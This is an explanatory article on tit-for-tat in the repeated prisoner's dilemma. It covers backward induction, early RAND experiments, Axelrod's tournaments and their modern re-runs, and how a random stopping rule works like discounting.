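# Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random end, and how graphical models represent it

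## The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Tit-for-tat is a rule for playing the same game repeatedly with the same partner. A player who follows it cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's move from the previous round. The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would be better off if neither did. Whether tit-for-tat benefits a player depends largely on how likely the two are to meet again. Game theorists can work this out with algebra or with a graphical model, a diagram whose arrows connect moves, chance events and payoffs.

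Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians to think about military strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

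### The payoffs

Without the story about prisoners, the prisoner's dilemma is a table of four numbers. Each number is what a player earns, given that player's own move and the other player's.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (T), the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (S). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma, and those in the table are the standard choice.

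If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is therefore better by 2 points or by 1, and a player can see this without predicting the other's move or knowing the other's payoffs. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

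That argument uses only the order of the four payoffs. In repeated play their sizes matter too, and theorists usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S. It rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With the standard payoffs, two rounds of mutual cooperation give each player 6 points, while one round as the exploiter and one as the victim give 5. If T were 7, taking turns would give 7. "Cooperate" would be a poor name for the move even in a single play of that game, because two players who each cooperated with probability 5/6, independently of each other, would average about 3.08 points, slightly more than the 3 they get from cooperating for certain.

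### Strategies and equilibria

A *round* is one play of the table. Both players move at the same time, and then each sees what the other did. A *history* is the record of both players' moves in all the rounds so far, for instance "both cooperated, then one defected". A *strategy* is a complete plan that fixes a move for every possible history, including those that would never occur if the player followed the strategy. "Always defect" and tit-for-tat are both strategies.

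The repeated game has many possible strategies. In a game of two rounds, a player has to plan for five situations, the opening and the four possible results of round one, which makes 2⁵ or 32 strategies. In a game of ten rounds, there are 349,525 situations, and the number of strategies is 2 raised to that power. Nobody compares them one by one, which is partly why so much of the literature concerns a few short rules.

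A *best reply* is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against a given opponent. Over ten rounds against a player who always defects, the best reply is also to always defect, which earns 10 points, because each round of cooperation loses a point. Grim trigger is a rule that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. The best reply to it is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. Cooperating throughout would earn 30, and defecting from the start only 14. No strategy is best against every opponent in the repeated game, so the simple argument from the single game no longer holds.

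A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other. In the single game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In the ten-round game, two players who always defect are in equilibrium. Two players who use grim trigger are not quite in equilibrium, because either could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round.

Nash's definition tests two strategies only along the course that the game actually takes, so a Nash equilibrium can include a bad plan for situations that never arise. Suppose one player always defects, and the other defects until it has itself cooperated twice, then always cooperates. The second player never starts cooperating, so in practice it always defects, whatever its opponent does. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if the second player had somehow cooperated twice, its strategy would have it keep cooperating with a constant defector,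 for 0 points a round instead of 1. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if its strategies remain best replies after every possible history, including those the players did not intend. Two players who always defect meet this stricter test, but the pair above does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where this example comes from, also lists a rule that defects unless the opponent cooperated in, say, the fifteenth round. With the standard payoffs, that rule is not in Nash equilibrium with constant defection, because the opponent could give up one point by cooperating in round fifteen and then get 5 points instead of 1 in round sixteen.

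### Ten rounds, with the end in sight

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. To find out what they should do, start at the end.

Round ten is the last, so the players face the single game and both defect. In round nine, they can foresee that round ten will bring each of them 1 point whatever they do now, so they face the original table with 1 added to every entry. Defection is still ahead by the same margin, so both defect again. In round eight the addition is 2 points, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

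| Round | Points still to come | Cooperating earns (other cooperates / defects) | Defecting earns (other cooperates / defects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 / 1 | 6 / 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 / 2 | 7 / 3 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1 | 9 | 12 / 9 | 14 / 10 |

This reasoning is called *backward induction*. It shows that constant defection by both players is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, which gives each player 10 points, while steady cooperation would give each 30.

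Without the stricter test, the ten-round game has many Nash equilibria, but both players defect in all ten rounds in every one of them. If somebody cooperated in a Nash equilibrium, there would be a last round in which that happened. A player who cooperated in that round could have gained immediately by defecting instead. This wouldn't lower the player's later earnings, because both players were already going to defect in every remaining round for 1 point each, and a player who keeps defecting can never earn less than that. The player would therefore do better by switching, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

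The induction needs two premises. Both players must know which round is the last, and each must know that the other knows it. Their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. The single game requires neither premise. In the repeated game, each step back from the end adds another expectation to the reasoning. To defect in round nine, I need only expect you to defect in round ten. To defect in round eight, I need to expect you to defect in round nine, which depends on whether you expect me to defect in round ten. Defecting in round one therefore depends on a chain of nine expectations.

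Wlodek Rabinowicz and other philosophers object that this second premise requires players to keep trusting in each other's rationality after seeing evidence against it. After eight rounds of mutual cooperation, which the theory rules out, each player would still have to be certain that the other will defect in round nine.

A little doubt about the rival's strategy is enough to overturn this result. Suppose a player thinks the rival is probably a constant defector but might be playing tit-for-tat. The player can find out by cooperating in round one. If the rival is a defector, the player loses 1 point by testing. If the rival plays tit-for-tat, cooperating through round nine and defecting in round ten earns 32 points, against 14 for defecting throughout. The test is worth making once the chance of tit-for-tat exceeds 1 in 19. In 1982, David Kreps and colleagues proved that even when both players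 are in fact rational, if each gives some probability to the other being a tit-for-tat player, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

Flood and Dresher tried their game on people almost as soon as they had it. They asked two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play it a hundred times in succession. The payoffs were lopsided, but each player's four numbers had the right order. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, gives them in pennies:

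| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player | 1 | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| Column player | 2 | 1 | ½ | −1 |

Over a hundred rounds, mutual defection would have earned the row player nothing and the column player 50 cents, while mutual cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. The players both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. Flood concluded that the Nash equilibrium was unlikely to be "in any realistic sense the correct solution". He described the game in a 1952 RAND report, and *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) brought six of his experiments to a wider readership.

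John Nash, whose equilibrium the experiment was testing, saw a draft and disagreed. Flood printed his comments as a footnote. Nash objected that the players had played, rather than a hundred separate games, "one large multimove game" in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. He granted that constant defection was still the equilibrium of that large game. But he described a pair of grim triggers that he called "very nearly at equilibrium", and said they would be fully at equilibrium in a game with "an indeterminate stop point". He thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back through, so he expected play suited to a game with no fixed end, plus some aggression in the last few rounds.

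Against grim trigger, the best that either RAND player could do was to cooperate 99 times and defect once. Compared with cooperating in all 100 rounds, this would have added half a penny to the row player's 50 pennies and one penny to the column player's 100. Roy Radner made this idea of near-optimal play precise in 1986, and *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) draws from his work the lesson that waiting until the final round to defect is not quite optimal but loses little in a long game. Suppose your rival plays grim trigger up to some round and defects from then on, and you don't know which round it will be. If you play grim trigger yourself and defect in the final round, then with the standard payoffs you fall at most 3 points short of the best reply, whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand. If you defect from the start, you can fall 18 points short over ten rounds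 and 198 over a hundred.

One long game between two colleagues is weak evidence. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if the game was repeated. *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) discusses other early experiments that found too little cooperation to support this, contrasts them with techniques that produced more, and attributes the contradiction to differences in method between economists and psychologists. Another weakness of the early work is that people who play only one long game, as Alchian and Williams did, have no chance to learn from its ending.

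Later experimenters fixed that by having each person play a series of ten-round games against new opponents. As Friedman and Oprea summarize the results, most experienced players still cooperate in the early rounds, but cooperation begins to decline around round five and is rare after round eight. Their own experiment compared single plays with eight-round games, using the same payoffs. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in either version. Once behaviour had settled, mutual cooperation was essentially absent from the single plays but stood at about 30 percent in the eight-round games. The rate varied widely among the eight-round games. The largest group had no mutual cooperation, while in about a third of the games both players cooperated at least three-quarters of the time.

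Backward induction also predicts that the payoffs should make no difference, as long as they are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. But *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which pools earlier experiments and adds a new one, reports that the parameters of the repeated game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start. Near the end of a game, people do seem to defect because they expect the other player to, but they rarely carry this reasoning back to the first move.

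Doubt about the rival and tolerance for small losses can each explain cooperation when both players know which round is last. Nash's remark about an indeterminate stop point suggests changing the game so that another round may always follow. Backward induction then has no known last round to start from. Defecting against a cooperator still brings 2 extra points immediately, but whichever round it happens in, the other player may get a chance to respond. What should a player do in this game, and how likely must another round be for cooperation to earn more points than defection?

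## The tit-for-tat rule and the rules it resembles

A player who hopes for cooperation in a game with no known last round needs a way to respond to defection, and tit-for-tat is about the simplest. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. These two instructions fix a move for every possible history, so they define a complete strategy. Several other rules sound similar but behave quite differently after a single defection, so we need to state tit-for-tat more formally before we can work out its payoff.

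### Three ways to write the rule

A machine with two states, C and D, can play tit-for-tat. It starts in C, and it cooperates when in C and defects when in D. After each round, it goes to C if the other player cooperated and to D if the other player defected. Grim trigger's machine is the same except that it never leaves D.

Tit-for-tat can also be written as a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the last round. The results are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the rule's own move first. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then cooperates after these results with probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0. A Bayesian network can use the same list as a conditional probability table. Baek and Kim (2008), in *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game*, write the rule as C|CDCD, which gives the opening move followed by the four replies. Each of the five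 letters can be C or D, so there are 32 rules of this kind.

Tit-for-tat's list has the same number after CC as after DC, and the same number after CD as after DD. The rule's own last move makes no difference, so two numbers are enough to describe it. A *reactive strategy* (α_C, α_D) cooperates with probability α_C after the other player's cooperation and α_D after the other player's defection. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), always cooperate is (1, 1) and always defect is (0, 0).

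The pair doesn't specify the opening move, which hardly matters in a long game for most reactive strategies. Suppose both players use (0.9, 0.1). If one opens with defection, the other's chance of cooperating in round two falls by 0.8. The first player's chance of cooperating in round three then falls by 0.8 × 0.8, and after twenty replies only about 1 percent of the effect remains. With (1, 0) the factor is 1, so the effect never fades. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, give the chance of cooperating in round one as a separate number and note that at (1, 0) the long-run payoff depends on it. Two players using (1, 0) get 3 points each per round if both open with cooperation and 1 point each if both open with defection. If only one opens with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5.

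Tit-for-tat's move depends only on the other player's last move. The code for the second of two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 shows this. In each round, the tournament program gave every rule six numbers: the other player's last move, the round number, the two running scores, a random number and the rule's own last move. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reprints tit-for-tat's function, which returns the first of these numbers and does not use the other five. Tit-for-tat cooperated in the first round because the tournament program supplied "cooperate" as the other player's previous move.

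So the rule does not depend on the payoffs, the score, the chance that the match will continue, how long it has lasted, or who started a run of defections. If the rival defects in reply to tit-for-tat's own defection, tit-for-tat defects again, as it would after an unprovoked defection.

### Six rules and one defection

Suspicious tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with a defection in round one. Tit-for-two-tats defects only if the rival defected in both of the last two rounds. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates in round one, then repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and changes it if the move earned P or S. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects.

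In the table, each rule plays six rounds against a rival who defects only in round two. The last column gives the rule's moves against a rival who defects in rounds two and three.

| Rule | Chance of cooperating after CC, CD, DC, DD | Moves, rival defects in round 2 | Points (rule / rival) | Moves, rival defects in rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | C C D C C C | 17 / 17 | C C D D C C |
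| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | D C D C C C | 19 / 14 | D C D D C C |
| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | C C D D D D | 23 / 8 | C C D D D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | C C D D D D | 23 / 8 | C C D C C C |
| Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | C C C C C C | 15 / 20 | C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | depends on two rounds | C C C C C C | 15 / 20 | C C C D C C |

One defection by the rival is not enough to tell all six rules apart. Grim trigger makes the same moves as win-stay lose-shift until the rival defects again, and always cooperate likewise matches tit-for-two-tats. As machines, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all start in state C and leave it when the rival defects. Grim trigger never returns to C, tit-for-tat returns when the rival cooperates, and win-stay lose-shift returns when the rival defects, because mutual defection earns only P and so counts as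 a loss.

Neither grim trigger nor win-stay lose-shift is a reactive strategy. Grim trigger depends on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's, because the player's own move shows whether the trigger has already gone off. Baek and Kim remark that grim trigger needs only the opponent's last move, but their own code for it gives different replies after CC and DC, even though the opponent cooperated in both.

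The points don't show which rule is best. This rival follows a script and never reacts, so always defecting would have earned 26 points, more than any of the six rules did. Tit-for-tat scored the same as the rival, as it would have against any script that ended in cooperation.

### Why tit-for-tat never wins a match

Call one repeated game between two players a match. Let xₜ be 1 if the rival defects in round t and 0 if the rival cooperates, and set x₀ = 0 to stand for tit-for-tat's cooperative opening. Tit-for-tat defects in round t exactly when xₜ₋₁ = 1. The amount by which the rival outscores tit-for-tat in round t is then

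(T − S)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

If the two make the same move, both earn the same and the expression is 0. If only the rival defects, the rival earns T and tit-for-tat earns S, a difference of T − S. If only tit-for-tat defects, the difference is the same size in the other direction. Adding up rounds 1 to n, every term in the middle cancels, which leaves

(T − S)(xₙ − x₀) = (T − S)xₙ.

So the rival finishes T − S ahead if it defected in the last round and level otherwise, which means tit-for-tat can never be ahead. The proof works for any number of rounds, so the result holds whether the end is fixed or random, provided both players have the same four payoffs.

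Each time the rival starts a run of defections, it gains T − S over tit-for-tat. It loses the same amount in the round when it returns to cooperation, because tit-for-tat is still defecting, so the two cancel. Baek and Kim show the same thing with a graph of the four possible results of a round. No path in the graph leads back to the state in which tit-for-tat is exploited without passing through the state in which it retaliates.

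The result limits how far tit-for-tat can fall behind its rival, but both can still do very badly. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) includes a 200-round match between tit-for-tat and Joss, a variant that defects 10 percent of the time after the other player cooperates. Joss made its first unprovoked defection in round six, and the two then took turns defecting. After Joss made a second unprovoked defection in round 25, both defected for the rest of the match. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, a gap of T − S, or 5. Steady cooperation would have given each player 600.

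### How it won a tournament anyway

A rule that never wins a match can still do well in a tournament that ranks players by total points. If two tit-for-tat players and one constant defector all play each other over ten rounds, the defector beats each tit-for-tat player 14 to 9, for a total of 28. Each tit-for-tat player gets 9 points against the defector and 30 against the other tit-for-tat player, for a total of 39, so the defector comes last despite winning both its matches.

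For his first tournament, Axelrod asked game theorists from five disciplines to submit computer programs for the repeated game. He received fourteen and added one that chose its moves at random. Each program played all the others and a copy of itself for 200 rounds at the standard payoffs. The entrants knew the length, so under backward induction every program would have defected throughout and scored 200 points a match. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program and came first with an average of 504 points. The top eight were all "nice", Axelrod's word for rules that are never the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

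Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the score of every pairing. Tit-for-tat never outscored an opponent and never trailed one by more than 5 points. Joss outscored twelve of its fourteen rivals and lost to none, but finished twelfth with an average of 304. The article's text lists the twelve wins under the eleventh-place program, but its scores show ten for that program. Across all the programs, Rapoport and colleagues found no significant relation between rank by points and rank by matches won.

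Nice rules nearly always got about 600 points from each other, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the other rules. Their scores against Downing mattered especially. This program kept estimating how its rival responded to cooperation and to defection, then chose whatever looked best in the long run. It began by assuming that its rival would not respond, so it defected in the first two rounds. Against tit-for-tat it scored 5 points and then 1 in those rounds, followed by 0 when it tried cooperating in the third. The two then cooperated for the remaining 197 rounds and finished with 597 points each. The program that used grim trigger never forgave the opening defection and got only 207 points from Downing. If tit-for-tat had also scored 207 there, its average would have dropped by 26 points and it would have finished fifth.

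Axelrod knew this. He named three programs that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was tit-for-two-tats, which he had sent to all the entrants as a sample submission. Another was Downing with more optimistic starting assumptions.

The tournament's format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues applied the original scores to a hypothetical two-stage contest, in which the fifteen programs split into three groups of five and the group winners meet in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of the contests, while the programs that had come second and sixth won 30 and 25 percent. In a final among nice programs, tit-for-tat cannot gain from playing Downing, and it can lose a few points to a program that defects at the very end.

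They also suspect that other payoffs would have produced another winner. Their example is T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. Here T − S is 400, and a player exploited once loses as much as 200 rounds of mutual cooperation would earn. They did not run that tournament, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

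### The second tournament, in 1980 and again in 2025

Axelrod held a second tournament because he did not think the first had settled the matter. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that the 62 entrants could study the first round's results before designing their programs. The random rule brought the field to 63. Many entrants tried to improve on tit-for-tat, but Anatol Rapoport resubmitted it unchanged and it won again.

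This time nobody knew which round would be the last. Axelrod announced that each move had a .00346 chance of ending the match, chosen so that half of all matches would last more than about 200 moves. But he actually drew five lengths at random before the tournament and used the same five for every pair. He listed only four of them, 63, 77, 151 and 308, but he also gave the average as 151, from which Knight and colleagues infer that the fifth was 156. The programs had no access to the lengths, so the end was as unpredictable to them as Axelrod had announced, but all the results depend on the same five draws.

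Nobody can repeat the first tournament because its programs are lost. For the second, the Fortran code of all 63 rules survives, but the program that ran the tournament does not. Knight and colleagues got the old code running on modern computers with as few changes as possible and connected it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran the tournament 25,000 times, using the five lengths for every pair.

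Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs, with an average of 2.88 points a round. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won another 31 percent and averaged 2.86. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the rival looks random or defects most of the time, and if so it switches to defection. The programs and game lengths were the same in every run, so the winner changed only because some programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat was the most likely winner in that field, but Borufsen's program could easily have won Axelrod's tournament instead.

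Most of the other programs moved by three places or fewer, but one rose from 46th to 36th, and another, by Danny Champion, dropped from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found that Champion's program did not reset its count of the rival's cooperative moves to zero at the start of a new match. They corrected this error for the re-runs, but they don't know whether it had affected the result in 1980.

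### Other opponents, and a little noise

The re-runs confirm that tit-for-tat was a strong entry in that field, but the field suited it. Cooperation made up 75 percent of all moves. The entrants had read about tit-for-tat's first victory, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with programs like it.

To see how much this mattered, Knight and colleagues first took the 209 rules in Axelrod-Python that had no counterpart among the original 63 and added one, two, three or four of them to the field. They tried every possible combination, which makes nearly 79 million different fields. Tit-for-tat still usually won, taking 85 percent of the fields with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. Knight and colleagues do not explain why the share rises with the fourth newcomer.

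Then they put in all 209 newcomers at once. They also tested what happens with noise, meaning a small chance in each round that a player's move comes out as the opposite of what the rule chose. The changes in tit-for-tat's rank are large:

| Field | Number of rules | Noise | Tit-for-tat's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second tournament, re-run | 63 | none | 1 |
| Second tournament, re-run | 63 | 1% | 28 |
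| With all of Axelrod-Python | 272 | none | 57 |
| With all of Axelrod-Python | 272 | 1% | 70 |
| With all of Axelrod-Python | 272 | 5% | 69 |

Noise hurts tit-for-tat because one accidental defection between two copies of the rule starts a round of alternating retaliation. In the field of 63, a program that had come 47th in 1980 won under 1 percent noise. Knight and colleagues admit that this comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had expected accidents. That doesn't defend tit-for-tat much, since a more forgiving program would have been a different rule. Tit-for-tat did better in an older tournament with 10 percent noise, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where it came sixth of 21, behind tit-for-two-tats and two versions of Downing.

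The result for the full library needs more caution. Most of the top places went to rules that machine learning had tuned by playing them against the library's own rules, which should help them in a tournament against many of the same opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that the library is not a neutral sample of possible rules, because people tend to contribute rules they hope will beat those already there. But machine learning cannot fully explain tit-for-tat's 57th place. Borufsen's program, which dates from the same tournament as tit-for-tat and had no such training, came sixteenth. In a mid-2000s contest that closely followed Axelrod's format, tit-for-tat came fourteenth of fifty.

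Tit-for-tat is weak in these fields because it responds only to the rival's previous move. Against a rival that moves at random, it averages 2.25 points a round, because copying random moves amounts to moving at random. Constant defection would average 3. Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection would earn 5 points a round, but tit-for-tat earns 3 because it never tests whether the rival would keep cooperating after a defection. Rules that test their rivals can gain these points, but a single test defection against grim trigger ends cooperation for good.

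Which of two similar rules ranks higher can depend on the other rules in the tournament. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of strategies*, the biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats in the second tournament. The rule would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th against the new programs in the second.

Baek and Kim's study of 32 rules shows how much a rule's success depends on whether there are others it can exploit. They calculated each rule's average payoff in very long matches against all 32, itself included. Tit-for-tat came fourteenth with 2.35 points a round, while six rules, including grim trigger and constant defection, tied for first with 3. The defectors earned their points from the many rules that keep cooperating with a rival who defects. Baek and Kim then let each rule's share of the population grow or shrink according to its payoff. The easily exploited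 rules disappeared, the defectors lost their source of points, and only four rules survived: grim trigger, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and a rule that responds to a defection by defecting for one round, then cooperates again whatever the rival does.

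## Ending the game at random

Baek and Kim averaged their rules' scores over very long matches, so a loss in the opening rounds barely changed the result. In a match that might stop after three rounds, the same loss matters much more. To weigh an early gain against a later loss, a player needs to know how likely the later rounds are to happen.

Under the *random stopping rule*, the players always play round one, and after every round a chance device such as a ten-sided die decides whether there will be another. The *continuation probability* δ is the chance of another round, so the stopping probability is 1 − δ. Both players know δ, it stays the same throughout, and neither player can affect the die. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, credit Roth and Murnighan with introducing the rule to laboratory experiments in 1978. Economists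 often call these games "infinitely repeated", although in practice they all end.

### How long the game lasts

The game reaches round t if each of the first t − 1 rolls of the die lets it continue, which happens with probability δ^(t−1). Round t is the last if the next roll then ends the game, so the game lasts exactly t rounds with probability δ^(t−1)(1 − δ). The length of the game therefore follows a *geometric distribution*.

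Each round adds 1 to the length if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected length is the sum of the chances of reaching each round:

L = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …

A game lasts more than m rounds with probability δ^m. Summing these probabilities from m = 0 gives the expected length, L = 1 + δ + δ² + …. The terms after the first add up to δL, so L = 1 + δL, and L = 1/(1 − δ). The median length is shorter. It is the smallest m for which δ^m is at most one half.

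With δ = 0.8, the expected length is five rounds:

| Round | Chance of reaching it | Chance that it is the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The median game lasts four rounds, and the most common length is one. The average is higher than the median because a few games are long, with about one in nine going past ten rounds.

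The stopping probability in Axelrod's second tournament, .00346, gives the median of 200 rounds that he wanted, but a mean of 1/.00346, or about 289. He drew five game lengths, and in a passage that Knight and colleagues reprint, he called their average of 151 "somewhat shorter than expected". That is just over half the mean, but five lengths from this distribution average 151 or less about one time in eight, so his draws were not unusual.

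If a game has reached round t, the chance that it reaches round t + k is δ^(t+k−1) divided by δ^(t−1), or δ^k, which doesn't depend on t. The expected number of rounds still to come is therefore δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), however long the game has lasted. With δ = 0.8, it is four in both round 1 and round 100. In a game of exactly ten rounds, by contrast, the number of rounds still to come falls from nine in the first round to zero in the last.

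Without a known last round, backward induction cannot start, but this alone doesn't make cooperation worthwhile. With δ = 0.1, nine games in ten stop after round one, so the players face nearly the same incentives as in a single game.

The timing of the die roll doesn't affect the players' incentives, provided they don't see the result early. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a laboratory design that uses this. People play in blocks of a fixed number of rounds, learn at the end of each block whether the game has already stopped, and earn money only for the rounds before the stop. This lets the experimenter observe longer stretches of play.

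### Why a random stop works like a discount

In an endless game with *discounting*, a point in any round counts δ times as much as a point in the round before. Economists use discounting to describe people who prefer to get a payoff sooner. For any pair of strategies, a player's discounted total in the endless game equals their expected total in the game with a random stop.

To prove it, fix the two strategies and let uₜ be the payoff that they give the player in round t if the game gets that far. If the strategies involve chance, let uₜ be the average payoff. The player collects uₜ if the game reaches round t, which has probability δ^(t−1), and otherwise collects nothing from that round. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the player expects

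u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

and this is the discounted total. With the standard payoffs the sum cannot exceed 5/(1 − δ), so it is finite and the order of adding up doesn't matter.

If both players cooperate in every round and δ = 0.8, adding up a player's expected points from each round gives 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 + … = 15. Averaging over the possible game lengths gives the same total, since the player gets 3 points with probability 0.2, 6 points with probability 0.16, 9 points with probability 0.128, and so on.

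The two games have the same average payoffs, but their individual outcomes can differ. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call games *strategically equivalent* if any given strategies earn the same expected payoffs in both, and *realisation-equivalent* if the strategies also produce the same probabilities for every payoff outcome. The random-stop and discounted games are only strategically equivalent. Two steady cooperators get exactly 15 points each in the endless discounted game. With a random stop, they get only 3 points one time in five, and 33 or more about one time in nine. Best replies and Nash equilibria depend only on expected payoffs, so any result about them in one game also holds in the other.

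### When the equivalence fails

The proof assumes that a player's payoff is the sum of the points from all rounds, that the player cares only about the expected total, that the die roll does not depend on the moves, and that players discount later rounds only because the game might end before them. Experimenters can partly control the first of these by how they pay participants.

Suppose an experimenter picks one round at random from those played and pays only for that one. This is a common arrangement. In a survey of experiments from leading journals that Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, cite, 56 percent paid for every round and 37.5 percent for one or more randomly chosen rounds. The expected payment is then the average payoff per round instead of the total. The first round gets extra weight, because it is certain to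 be the chosen round in a game that stops immediately, has half a chance in a game of two rounds, and so on. With δ = 0.8, a point in each round is worth this much relative to a point in round one:

| Payment | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | All later rounds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| Last round only | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| One round at random | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

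A player in round one therefore has much less reason to give up points now to gain in later rounds. The distortion is even greater in longer games. Chandrasekhar and Xandri calculate that at δ = 0.95, the future is worth less than 30 percent of what it should be when the game starts. The bias fades as the game goes on, but by then each new round has little effect on the average, so the player has less and less reason to care what happens in it.

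The assumption that players care only about the expected total, which economists call *risk neutrality*, can fail even if the experimenter pays for every round. Suppose extra money matters less to people the more they have already earned, so that a total of x points is worth √x to them. At δ = 0.8, such a player chooses between 3 points in every round and 13 points in round one with nothing afterwards. The first option has the higher expected total, 15 against 13. But its total depends on the die, and the average of the total's square root is about 3.55, while the square root of 13 is 3.61, so the player takes the 13 points.

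That answer is wrong if the experiment is meant to imitate an endless game in which people use up each payoff as it arrives. In that game, a player would value each round's payoff separately and then discount it. The steady stream would be worth 5 × √3, or 8.66, and the single payment would still be worth 3.61.

Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, show that paying only for the last round avoids the problem. Round t is the last with probability δ^(t−1)(1 − δ), which shrinks by a factor of δ each round, just as discount weights do. Since the player is paid for only one round, earlier winnings can't make later ones matter less. In the example, the steady stream is now worth √3, or 1.73, because the last round always pays 3 points. The 13 points are worth 0.2 × √13, or 0.72, because the player receives them only if the game stops after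 round one. Both values are exactly a fifth of those in the endless game, so their ranking is the same. Chandrasekhar and Xandri, who independently found the same scheme, prove that it is the only one in a broad class that works for every way of valuing money in which more is better.

The theoretical problem seems to have little practical effect when the sums are small. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that when Sherstyuk and colleagues had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the players behaved similarly whether they were paid for all rounds or only for the last. Dal Bó and Fréchette see no evidence against paying for every round, but advise experimenters never to pay for one round chosen at random.

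If the chance of stopping depends on the players' moves, no single discount factor fits all strategies, because the chance of reaching round t depends on the strategies. For example, suppose the game continues with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation and 0.5 after anything else. Two players who always cooperate will then play ten rounds on average, while two who always defect will play two.

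Other discounting is much easier to handle. Suppose an impatient player values a point in the next round at β times a point now. The game reaches round t with probability δ^(t−1), and the player discounts a payoff in that round by β^(t−1). The payoff's weight is the product, (βδ)^(t−1), so the player behaves like a patient player whose continuation probability is βδ. With β = 0.95 and δ = 0.8, the combined factor is 0.76, and one point per round is worth about 4.2 points in total, instead of the 5 it would be worth to a patient player.

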